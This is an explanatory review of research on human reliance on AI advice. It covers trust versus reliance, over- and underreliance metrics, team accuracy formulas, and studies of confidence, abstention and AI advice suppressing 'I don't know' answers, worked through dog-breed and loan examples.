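# Human reliance on AI advice and the accuracy of human-AI teams when uncertainty differs from case to case

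## What do reliance, trust and calibration mean here?

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system gives a recommendation and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist may read a scan with a program's finding beside it, or a loan officer may see a computed risk score before deciding on a loan. Research on these decisions grew out of older work on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. Researchers mainly study when people follow a recommendation, when they would do better to ignore it, and whether person and machine together decide more accurately than either alone.

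Suppose a woman has to name the breed of a large grey and white dog in a photograph. She thinks it is a Siberian husky and puts her chance of being right at 60%. Then an AI suggests that it is an Alaskan malamute. She can keep her answer or change it.

The photograph is one case (many papers write "instance"), and the 60% is her self-confidence on that case. Her trust is how far she believes she can depend on the AI, and her reliance is what she does, meaning whether her final answer follows its suggestion. She and the AI may both confuse huskies with malamutes, but neither would have had trouble with a Dalmatian. Uncertainty that differs from case to case like this is instance-specific. A region is a group of photographs that share features and on which human or AI accuracy is similar. The high-confidence region contains the cases where people are sure of their own answer, and the low-confidence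 region contains the rest. Some papers call these the alignment and complementarity regions, while others use "complementarity region" only for cases where the AI errs and people do not.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See (2004), gives the usual definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which an observer can record. Lee and See connected the two through a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

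Parasuraman and Riley (1997) listed trust as one of several influences on the use of automation, including mental workload and risk. They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Lee and See gave examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

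Because trust is not the only thing that affects reliance, people can rely on advice they don't trust. A client may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option available. One participant in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a designer working outside their expertise, was the least comfortable in the study with delegating to AI and said of asking it for help, "But I need to." Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily, partly because asking a human expert meant crossing social barriers. Someone could also trust advice without relying on it. The woman at the screen may think the AI is excellent and still overrule it because the dog in the photograph is her own.

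People's reliance on an AI can change without a change in their trust. In *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024), 258 people planned trips with an AI's help. On complex and uncertain tasks, they relied on the AI more, and less appropriately, but their trust did not change. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores for subjective reliance on the AI correlated moderately (0.425) with how often people followed its advice, leaving about four fifths of the variation unexplained.

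Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) therefore argued in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* for measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance by behaviour. They contrasted two experiments from 2019. Lai and Tan reported that explanations raised "trust", by which they meant the share of machine predictions that people followed. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a survey scale and found that explanations had no effect on it. Both results can be true because only the second concerns trust in Lee and See's sense.

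### Four outcomes of a disagreement

When the woman and the AI disagree and one of them is right, she can switch to the AI's answer or keep her own, and either choice can be right or wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) sets out these four outcomes, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scheme.

| True breed | Her first answer | AI's advice | Her final answer | Outcome |
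|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malamute | Husky (wrong) | Malamute (right) | Malamute | Correct AI reliance |
| Malamute | Husky (wrong) | Malamute (right) | Husky | Underreliance |
| Husky | Husky (right) | Malamute (wrong) | Husky | Correct self-reliance |
| Husky | Husky (right) | Malamute (wrong) | Malamute | Overreliance |

Two ratios summarise many such decisions. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects after seeing right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps after seeing wrong advice. Both would equal 1 for someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the advice.

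A cruder measure is uptake, the share of all disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls it the switch fraction. Uptake doesn't measure discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. For example, the AI might be right in ten of 20 disagreements and the person right in the other ten. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in eight of the cases where it is right and two of the cases where it is wrong has an uptake of 50%. Someone who switches in five of each has the same uptake but shows no discrimination, because they switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong.

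Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows why the two ratios need to be read together. In 2023 they had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants corrected 29.6% of their wrong answers when the advice was right and kept 71.9% of their right answers when it was wrong. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. This looks more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the second ratio. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, the first ratio rose to 38.9% and the second stayed about level at 69.5%, so participants got somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. Average trust hardly differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale).

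Later evidence on explanations is less encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

"Overreliance" in this scheme describes an outcome and implies no fault. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time on a two-way choice and a person alone is right half the time. The person does best by always following the AI. The person's own guess would have been right on about half of the AI's errors, and these cases count as overreliance, although nobody could have chosen better in advance. A person can tell good advice from bad only when the AI's errors follow a pattern that the person can recognise.

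When there are more than two possible answers, as with dog breeds, the woman and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. For example, she may say husky and the AI malamute when the dog is neither. Uptake includes such disagreements, but the four outcomes do not.

### Why agreement reveals nothing

If the AI had also suggested a husky, her final answer of "husky" would not have shown whether she relied on the AI. She could have deferred to the suggestion, weighed it, or never looked at it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude every case in which the first answer matches the advice.

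This avoids an error that can be large. If a person and an AI independently name the same breed on 70 of 100 photographs, and the person ignores every suggestion, the final answers still match the AI's on 70. A researcher who counted matches would report 70% agreement even though the advice had no influence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, eight of which reported this agreement fraction. About ten of the 22 used an approach to overreliance that counts any final answer matching wrong advice, even when the person had given the same wrong answer before seeing it. Overreliance rates from those studies include mistakes that people would have made alone, so they are not comparable with rates from the four-outcome scheme.

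### Two experimental designs

To know whether advice changed an answer, a researcher needs some idea of what the answer would have been without it. In the first common design, each participant answers, sees the advice, and then answers again, so the researcher observes the unaided answer directly. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this answer-first design. Researchers can use it to measure uptake, all four outcomes and discrimination. If participants also rate their self-confidence before seeing the advice, researchers can check whether they switch mainly where they were unsure.

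However, answering before seeing the advice changes the task. People who have already answered "husky" may anchor on it, and they have also had time to study the picture. Schemmer and colleagues thought this might explain why their participants switched so seldom, and cited work from 2021 in which answering alone first reduced overreliance. People may therefore follow advice less often in such experiments than in a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start. Some people might also change their answers on a second look, even without advice.

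The second design compares a group that works without advice with a group that sees the advice together with the case. With random assignment, the difference in accuracy between the groups estimates the effect of providing advice, and nobody has to commit to an answer beforehand. Suppose 40% of the unaided group name a photograph "malamute", compared with 65% of the group that sees "malamute" as the suggestion. The advice has then produced a net gain of 25 "malamute" answers per 100 people. Assuming that it turned nobody against that answer, it persuaded 25 of the 60 who would have disagreed, an uptake of about 42% on that photograph. But the researcher cannot tell whose answers the advice changed or how sure those people would have been without it, and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

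As a compromise, Schemmer and colleagues suggested showing people the advice immediately and using a model built from other people's unaided answers to estimate what each person would have answered without it. They regarded this too as an approximation.

### Calibrated confidence and calibrated trust

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often a person is right. Suppose the woman names the breed in 100 photographs, claiming 90% confidence on 50 of them and 60% on the other 50. If she gets 45 of the first group right and 30 of the second, her confidence is perfectly calibrated. If she gets only 35 of the first group right, she is overconfident there, because she claimed 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time.

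Calibration alone does not make confidence ratings useful. Another person might claim 75% confidence on every photograph and get 75 of the 100 right. That person is as well calibrated as she is and has the same total score, but unlike hers, that person's ratings don't indicate which photographs they need help with.

The same distinction applies to trust. Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them and distrust when it falls short. They also defined resolution, which is how finely trust separates levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely it follows particular functions, situations or moments. Trust without these properties can match a system's average capability but miss most of the variation around that average.

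Imagine that the AI is right on 80% of photographs overall: 99% on the half that show distinctive breeds and 61% on the half that show look-alikes. The woman has learned the 80% figure and applies it to every picture. Her trust is exactly right on average and 19 points off in each region. It also leads her to the wrong choice in both. On distinctive breeds she is right 90% of the time, so she sticks to her own answer against an AI that she rates at 80%, when its real accuracy there is 99%. On look-alikes she is right 70% of the time, so she gives way to an AI whose real accuracy is 61%. (Within a region, whichever of the two is more accurate is also right more often when they disagree, because the cases that both get right cancel out.)

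The AI is either right or wrong about any single photograph. The 61% probability applies to the region as a whole, so a person can use it only after recognising that the photograph belongs to that region.

All these measures need a known right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers have applied trust calibration to problems that have none. In their example, an AI correctly tells a hiker which path is shorter, and the hiker takes it, is caught in a storm without shelter and is injured. The accuracy of the advice does not settle whether following it was a good decision. Their objection still leaves the measures usable for tasks with a known answer, such as identifying breeds or making diagnoses that a later test confirms.

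### Complementarity

A team achieves complementarity when it is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the condition in terms of error: the team's loss on a set of cases must be smaller than the lesser of the two individual losses. In terms of accuracy,

accuracy of team > max(accuracy of person, accuracy of AI).

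If the woman scores 70% alone, the AI 80% and the two together 78%, the advice has helped her, but the team falls short of complementarity because the AI scored higher alone. Schemmer and colleagues' participants did not achieve complementarity either. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. The group that saw explanations scored 53.9% before the advice and 56.3% after it, a difference too small to establish that the team outperformed the people alone.

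The standard is relative, so two poor judges who score 52% and 55% meet it if they reach 58% together. It also can't guide a person making a decision, because it can only be checked once the right answers are known. And because researchers compute it over a whole set of cases, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, an overall gain can hide failures in subgroups. For example, a team may beat both of its members over 100 photographs but do worse on the ones of sled dogs than the person would have done alone.

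## How does team accuracy follow from human accuracy, AI accuracy and reliance?

Suppose a loan officer has to judge whether each of 200 small firms will repay a loan. Half are established firms, which the officer knows well and judges correctly 90% of the time. The other half are new, and the officer judges them correctly only 50% of the time. An AI judges 70% of the established firms and 80% of the new ones correctly. Across all 200 firms, the officer alone is right 70% of the time and the AI alone 75%.

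Suppose the officer adopts the AI's answer on half of the applications and decides the other half alone. If the officer follows the AI on the new firms, the team gets 90 established firms and 80 new ones right, or 85% overall. If the officer picks the half at random, accuracy is midway between the officer's and the AI's for each type of firm, at 80% for established firms and 65% for new ones, which averages 72.5%. If the officer follows the AI only on established firms, perhaps because its reports on them are longer and look more thorough, the team scores 60%. Team accuracy therefore varies by up to 25 points with the same amount of reliance.

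Accuracy could still be higher than 85%. If the officer and the AI make their errors independently within each region, the AI is correct on 70% of the established firms the officer gets right and on 70% of those the officer gets wrong. The 200 applications then divide as follows.

| | Established firms | New firms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 40 | 103 |
| Only the officer right | 27 | 10 | 37 |
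| Only the AI right | 7 | 40 | 47 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 10 | 13 |

Someone who chose the right answer whenever either the officer or the AI had it would get 187 of the 200 right, or 93.5%. This ceiling would be lower if the officer and the AI tended to get the same firms wrong.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Reliance can change the result only in the 84 cases where the officer and the AI disagree. The two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues cover exactly these cases, and for the loan example they are:

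relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected ÷ the 47 that only the AI had right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ the 37 that only the officer had right

An officer who follows the AI only on new firms corrects 40 of the 47 errors and keeps 27 of the 37 right answers, so the ratios are 85% and 73%. The next table gives the same counts for other ways of relying on the AI. Its third column includes the 116 cases where the officer and the AI agree from the start.

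| Where the officer follows the AI | Team accuracy | Final answers matching the AI | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 70% | 58% | 0% | 100% |
| Established firms only | 60% | 75% | 15% | 27% |
| A random half | 72.5% | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| New firms only | 85% | 83% | 85% | 73% |
| Everywhere | 75% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If the officer never abandons an answer that the AI shares, the ratios and the counts together fix the team's accuracy:

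team accuracy = (103 + 47 × relative AI reliance + 37 × relative self-reliance) ÷ 200.

The two ratios alone would not determine the team's score, because their weights depend on how often only the human or only the AI is right. With a stronger AI, the 47 for the AI would grow and the 37 for the human would shrink, so the same ratios would give a different score.

The formula also shows why switching at random cannot beat the AI. A person who switches at random is equally likely to switch whether the advice is right or wrong, so the two ratios add up to 1. The officer's expected total is then 103 + 37 + 10 × relative AI reliance, which reaches the AI's 150 only if the officer always switches.

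Schemmer and colleagues used the term "appropriate reliance" only for pairs of ratios that produce complementarity. The officer's ratios of 85% and 73% meet that standard.

### Limits on accuracy in yes-or-no tasks

Researchers often don't know what people would have answered alone. They may know only the AI's accuracy, a, and the share of final answers that match the AI's, r. Unlike uptake, r includes cases where the person and the AI would have agreed anyway. On a yes-or-no task, a and r alone limit how accurate the team can be.

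To derive the limits, let x be the share of all cases in which the AI is right and the final answer matches it. The other matches, r − x, are with wrong advice. The AI is wrong in a share 1 − a of cases, so the person overrides wrong advice in (1 − a) − (r − x) of them. With only two possible answers, each of these overrides produces the right answer. Therefore

team accuracy = x + (1 − a) − (r − x) = 1 − a − r + 2x.

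Since x cannot be larger than a or r, accuracy is at most 1 − |r − a|. Nor can x be smaller than zero or than a + r − 1, the overlap that must exist when a and r add up to more than 1. This gives the lower limit:

|a + r − 1| ≤ team accuracy ≤ 1 − |r − a|.

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, discussed this range for an AI that is right two thirds of the time. When people follow it two thirds of the time, the team's accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. For people who follow it 90% of the time, the paper gives a range of 43.3% to 77.7%, but the correct range is 56.7% to 76.7%. In 30 cases, for example, the AI gets 20 right and the person overrides it three times, so the team gets 23 right if all three overrides are correct and 17 if all three are mistaken.

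In the table above, the officer who follows the AI only on established firms matches it on 75% of applications, which equals the AI's accuracy. 100% accuracy is possible only at this matching rate, yet this officer scores 60%, the lowest in the table. Accuracy at this rate can range from 50% to 100%. For the officer who follows the AI only on new firms, the range is 58% to 92%.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) worked out the full range in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* and showed that a team cannot beat the AI if r is below 2a − 1. This threshold is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. A person who overrides the 90%-accurate AI on a quarter of cases therefore cannot beat it, even if those overrides correct every AI error. There is no similar threshold for following the AI too often, because a person who overrides it only once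 still beats it if that override is correct.

They also calculated what to expect from someone whose overrides have nothing to do with whether the AI is right:

expected accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a).

With a and r both at 70%, the expected accuracy is 58%. Jakubik and colleagues hypothesised in 2022 that people would land near the middle of the range, here 70%, so overriding the AI blindly gives lower accuracy than they hypothesised. Expected accuracy rises with r whenever the AI is right more than half the time. An explanation or a new screen layout can therefore raise accuracy just by making people follow the AI more.

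A score above this line is weak evidence that people assess the advice. The officer who ignores the AI completely still agrees with it on 58% of applications. At that rate of agreement, the formula predicts 54% accuracy, but the officer scores 70%. The extra 16 points come from the officer's knowledge of established firms.

Luck also affects team accuracy when there are few decisions. If the AI is right on seven cases out of ten and a person follows it on seven chosen at random, the team is more accurate than the AI 18.3% of the time. If the AI is right on 60 cases out of 100 and the person follows it on 95 chosen at random, the team is more accurate about 31% of the time.

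Schoeffer and colleagues applied the framework to earlier experiments. In a 2021 experiment on recidivism by Liu and colleagues, participants who saw fixed explanations matched the AI on 85.9% of cases and scored 61.5%, against about 67% for the AI alone. They overrode right advice on 10.0% of all cases and wrong advice on only 4.1%, much as if they had chosen at random which advice to override. In Schoeffer and colleagues' own experiment, published in 2024, the AI was right 57.1% of the time. Participants who saw no explanations matched it on 59.6% of cases, almost the ideal rate. At that rate they could have scored 97%, but they scored 59.5%.

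With more than two possible answers, a person can override wrong advice and still be wrong. The upper limit stays the same, but the lower one falls to zero whenever a + r is below 1.

### Relying the wrong amount and relying in the wrong places

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy is lost by following the AI too much or too little, and how much by following it on the wrong cases. They did this by comparing real people with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given all that, and picks one of the two.

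Guo and colleagues' framework uses four scores. The baseline is the score from always following whichever party is better on average. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. The third score is the best the ideal decision-maker could reach if forced to adopt the AI's answer in the same share of disagreements as the real person. This share is the uptake defined earlier, which Guo and colleagues call the reliance level. The fourth score is the real person's. The gap between the benchmark and the third score is the reliance loss, caused by relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between the third score and the real person's score is the discrimination loss, caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark, which is the most that combining the two parties could add.

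Suppose only the type of firm indicates how reliable the two answers are. The baseline in the loan example is then the AI's accuracy of 75%. The benchmark is 85%, which the ideal decision-maker reaches by switching to the AI's answer in all 50 disagreements about new firms and none of the 34 about established ones. The ideal uptake is therefore 50 of the 84 disagreements, or about 60%.

The officer who follows the AI in a random half of the 84 disagreements switches 42 times and scores 72.5%. An ideal decision-maker limited to 42 switches would make all of them on new firms, where the AI is right in four out of five disagreements, and would score 82.6%. The officer therefore loses 10.1 points by switching in the wrong cases, and another 2.4 points by switching too rarely. In Guo and colleagues' units, these losses are 1.01 and 0.24. They add up to more than 1 because the officer does worse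 than the baseline.

Telling this officer to rely on the AI more would hardly help. If the officer reached the ideal uptake of 60% but still switched at random, the score would be 73.0%, a gain of half a point. To gain the other 12 points, the officer would have to know which applications to hand over. By contrast, the officer who follows the AI on every application loses all ten points by relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues measure losses in score for a similar reason. If two advisers are equally good on every case, someone can be far from the ideal uptake without losing any points.

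They applied the method to three older experiments. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from also having their answers, so almost no behaviour could have produced complementarity. Bansal and colleagues' 2021 study used law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

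In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2022 image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, where answering first brought how often people followed the AI closer to the ideal but lowered accuracy. Answering first seems to make people rely on the AI less without making them better at choosing when to rely on it.

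The size of the discrimination loss depends on what the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. In real experiments almost every case is unique, so nobody can observe how often each answer is right on cases exactly like it. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the experimental data as the whole truth, which in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know the answers. In the loan example, this would raise the benchmark from 85% to the 93.5% ceiling. Even the officer who follows the AI on exactly the new firms would then appear to have a discrimination loss of seven points, although the officer could not avoid that loss by knowing the type of firm. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower benchmark. They reached the same conclusions, so the comparison between the two losses is more reliable than the size of either.

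### "Follow the AI when it is right"

The most common definition of appropriate reliance is accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies this definition to lawyers who use AI, and proposes measuring how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates are useful for judging a team afterwards, but the person making the decision can't follow the definition as a rule, because someone who already knew whether the AI was right would not need its advice.

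The officer who follows the AI only on new firms does as well as the available information allows. The AI is wrong about 50 of the 200 firms, and this officer's final answer matches the AI's on 23 of them. A study that counts every match with wrong advice as overreliance would report a rate of 46%. In 13 of the 23 cases, the officer had made the same mistake unaided. In the other ten, the officer gave up a right answer, which also counts as overreliance in the four-outcome scheme. But those ten were among 50 disagreements in which the AI was right 40 times, so an officer who refused to switch would have kept ten right answers and missed 40.

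Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) call the common definition of appropriate reliance "outcome-graded", because it judges reliance by how things turned out. In their example, an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the common definition, following the advice is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though no one could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld propose judging the person's strategy instead. Reliance is then appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever it is more likely than they are to be right, given what they can know at the time.

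Perfect outcome-graded reliance does not guarantee an accurate team either. Fok and Weld describe two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let them tell when it is right. Each person accepts the right advice and otherwise answers alone. One is 80% accurate without help and the other 50%, so their teams are 82% and 55% accurate. Both people have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance because they always reject wrong advice, even when their own answer is also wrong.

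Guo and colleagues object that the common definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. Suppose the officer adopts the AI's answer in 90% of disagreements, chosen at random, and scores 74.5%. The AI alone scores 75%, which suggests the officer should have followed it more. Yet about 33 of the officer's errors are cases of overreliance and only five are cases of underreliance, which suggests following it less. The right diagnosis depends on whether the officer can distinguish the two kinds of firm. An officer who can't should follow the AI every time, while one who can should follow it less often and only on new firms.

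Scores built on the common definition can also rise when people have become no better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, people who follow it more will accept more right advice than wrong advice, which raises their score. This may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where explanations raised the score but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%).

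How to judge the strategy depends on what the person could have known. Suppose the officer knows only that their own overall accuracy is 70% and the AI's is 75%. Their best strategy is then to follow the AI in every case. This is rational even though it loses all 37 answers that only the officer had right, which is the maximum possible overreliance. Fok and Weld point out that a strategy based only on past averages can never achieve complementarity. The person also needs information about the case at hand. Experienced photographers, for example, leave their camera on automatic exposure most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it goes wrong. The AI's answer can also provide such information. If the AI rarely raises false alarms, a person can accept its alarms and check only its all-clears.

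The person also has to judge their own accuracy, and Fok and Weld accept that their proposal can lower a team's performance when people judge it badly. An officer who believed they were 85% accurate on new firms would see no reason to follow an AI that is 80% accurate on them. They would keep their own answer on every application and be 70% accurate overall, five points below the AI.

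## When do people accept AI advice, and when do they override it?

### Self-confidence

People's confidence in their own answer is the best-supported predictor of whether they follow an AI's advice. In 2022, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (*Human Confidence in Artificial Intelligence and in Themselves*) had people solve chess puzzles with an AI that suggested moves. Participants' confidence in themselves, rather than in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. They often blamed themselves for the AI's failures and kept relying on it when it performed badly.

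Wang, Lu and Yin reached a compatible result in the same year by another method. In *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?* they defined many possible models of how a person weighs a recommendation and searched for the one that best fitted recorded decisions. The best model included the person's own judgment and confidence, and allowed for a tendency to distort confidence levels when weighing the options.

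The more recent *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) followed 23 experienced trivia players, who competed in nine teams over 24 matches of a quiz tournament. For each game, each team drafted two AI agents from a pool of 16 that other people had built, mostly on language models from 2024 and early 2025. On "bonus" questions, the humans agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The published version, whose figures differ slightly from the preprint's, covers 1,440 of these decisions. In about half of them, the humans had no answer or were unsure of theirs, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. One of the researchers judged the players' confidence from video recordings, which is less precise than having the players rate it themselves.

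Following the AI when unsure is a good rule if the AI is more accurate than the person on those cases. In the tournament it probably was. The AI was right in 73.4% of the cases where the humans had no answer or doubted theirs, while the humans' first answers were right on 42.6% of all questions. But a person's self-confidence is a clue to their own accuracy, and an AI can be equally inaccurate or worse on the same cases.

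The teams' final answers were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 59.2% for an AI picked at random from each team's two. Gor and colleagues report that underreliance was more common than overreliance, at 3.7% against 1.5%, but there were also many more chances for it. The humans were wrong and at least one of their AIs was right on 37.9% of questions, while the humans were right and both AIs wrong on only 3.0%. Teams followed misleading AI advice 12% of the time, so overreliance was low in large part because the advice was rarely misleading.

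In the other part of the game, teams more often relied on the AI too much. On "tossup" questions, an AI teammate could answer by itself, at the team's risk, unless the humans had muted it beforehand. Gor and colleagues compared when teams muted an AI with the best possible moment to do so, chosen with full knowledge of the questions to come. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. Late muting is a form of overreliance, but some of it is unavoidable because a team has no reason to mute an AI until it sees the AI fail. Muting still earned points for eight of the nine teams.

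### People who think they are experts

Self-confidence can also be a general belief about one's own competence. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch. The AI always recommended a good option, and participants never learned whether their choices were good.

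In a control group that received AI advice on every decision, people who rated their own financial skill in the top 30% of the sample accepted the AI's recommendation 38.2% of the time in the last two decisions. Everyone else in the group accepted it 73.4% of the time. In the other group, the AI displayed only "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the task. The instructions had said that the AI would advise when it judged its input to be beneficial.

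Abstention raised later acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3% among the self-rated experts. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues found that the effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, but found no sign that it depended on how accurate people's first answers were.

The gain among self-rated experts came from preventing a decline in how often they accepted advice. When their first answer was wrong, the two groups of experts initially accepted similar shares of recommendations, 56.7% and 60.6%. Acceptance then fell to 41.4% among those who always received advice and rose slightly, to 67.2%, among those whose AI had sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing advice with one's own opinion. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the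 AI sometimes abstained, but reported effort accounted for an estimated 2.3 percentage points, compared with a total difference of about 15, so most of the difference needs another explanation.

The experiment also can't show whether abstention helps people recognise bad advice, because the AI never gave any. Its self-rated experts ended up more accurate partly because accepting more of this AI's advice could not lower their accuracy.

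### AI advice and "I don't know"

People who are unsure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how having an AI available affects this choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text, and a small language model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered the questions incorrectly almost every time. Participants could leave any answer blank or write that they didn't know.

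In the first experiment, participants in the AI group could ask the model each question. The second used prerecorded wrong answers instead of live ones because the live model had sometimes failed to respond. The third and fourth kept the recorded answers, but half of the participants now gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The fourth also repeated the payment rule at every question. In the fifth, participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

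| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2 (310 people) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
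| 5 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment, but it also replaced answers that people would have got right. Without payment, the share of right answers across the last three experiments fell from 27.5% when participants worked alone to 9.2% with the AI. Their average confidence, measured only in the third experiment, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

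When participants were paid, answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. By that standard, people answered too often even without the AI. In the third experiment, paid participants without AI were right on 33% of questions and wrong on 46%, losing an average of 1.3 cents per question. Those with AI were right on 17% and wrong on 81%, losing an average of 6.4 cents. Payment led people to consult the AI on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4, and to get more answers right.

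Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot count as sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. Judged by results, that is true, but participants could not have known how bad this AI was, so their reliance may still have been appropriate by Fok and Weld's standard. Someone who doesn't remember a film and has seen chatbots answer such questions correctly may reasonably expect this one to be right too. When the researchers put the same six questions to three leading models, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. The correct answers that participants lost by following the advice are stronger evidence of a mistake, although people who half-remembered a detail might also have had reason to defer. Whether a mostly accurate AI would reduce "I don't know" answers as much is untested, but such a reduction would do much less harm.

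### Judging an AI by whether it agrees

Outside experiments, people often learn late, or never, whether advice was right. In 2021 Lu and Yin studied how people rely on an AI when they have little such feedback (*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*). In three experiments, participants who received no information about the AI's performance judged it by how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt sure, and relied on it more when it agreed more often. This effect changed once participants learned the AI's overall accuracy, and it also depended on how confident they were when they disagreed with the AI.

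It is reasonable to judge an AI by how often it agrees with people when they feel sure. If they are usually right in those cases, an AI that often contradicts them is probably poor. But this test can favour an AI that shares a person's mistakes over a more accurate one. Suppose a woman feels sure about 20 photographs of dogs and is right about 18. An AI that is right about all 20 will contradict her twice, while one that makes the same two mistakes will agree with her every time. The test also leaves out the cases where she is unsure and needs help. An AI that recognises every Dalmatian may still confuse huskies with malamutes, but its agreement with her about Dalmatians will make her rely on it for huskies and malamutes too.

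In the quiz tournament, teams were more likely to keep a wrong answer when an AI agreed with it. When one of the two AIs gave the same wrong answer as the humans' first answer and the other AI gave the correct one, teams most often kept their wrong answer. Underreliance rose to 60.7% in these cases, according to the main analysis in Gor and colleagues (their introduction gives 57.6%).

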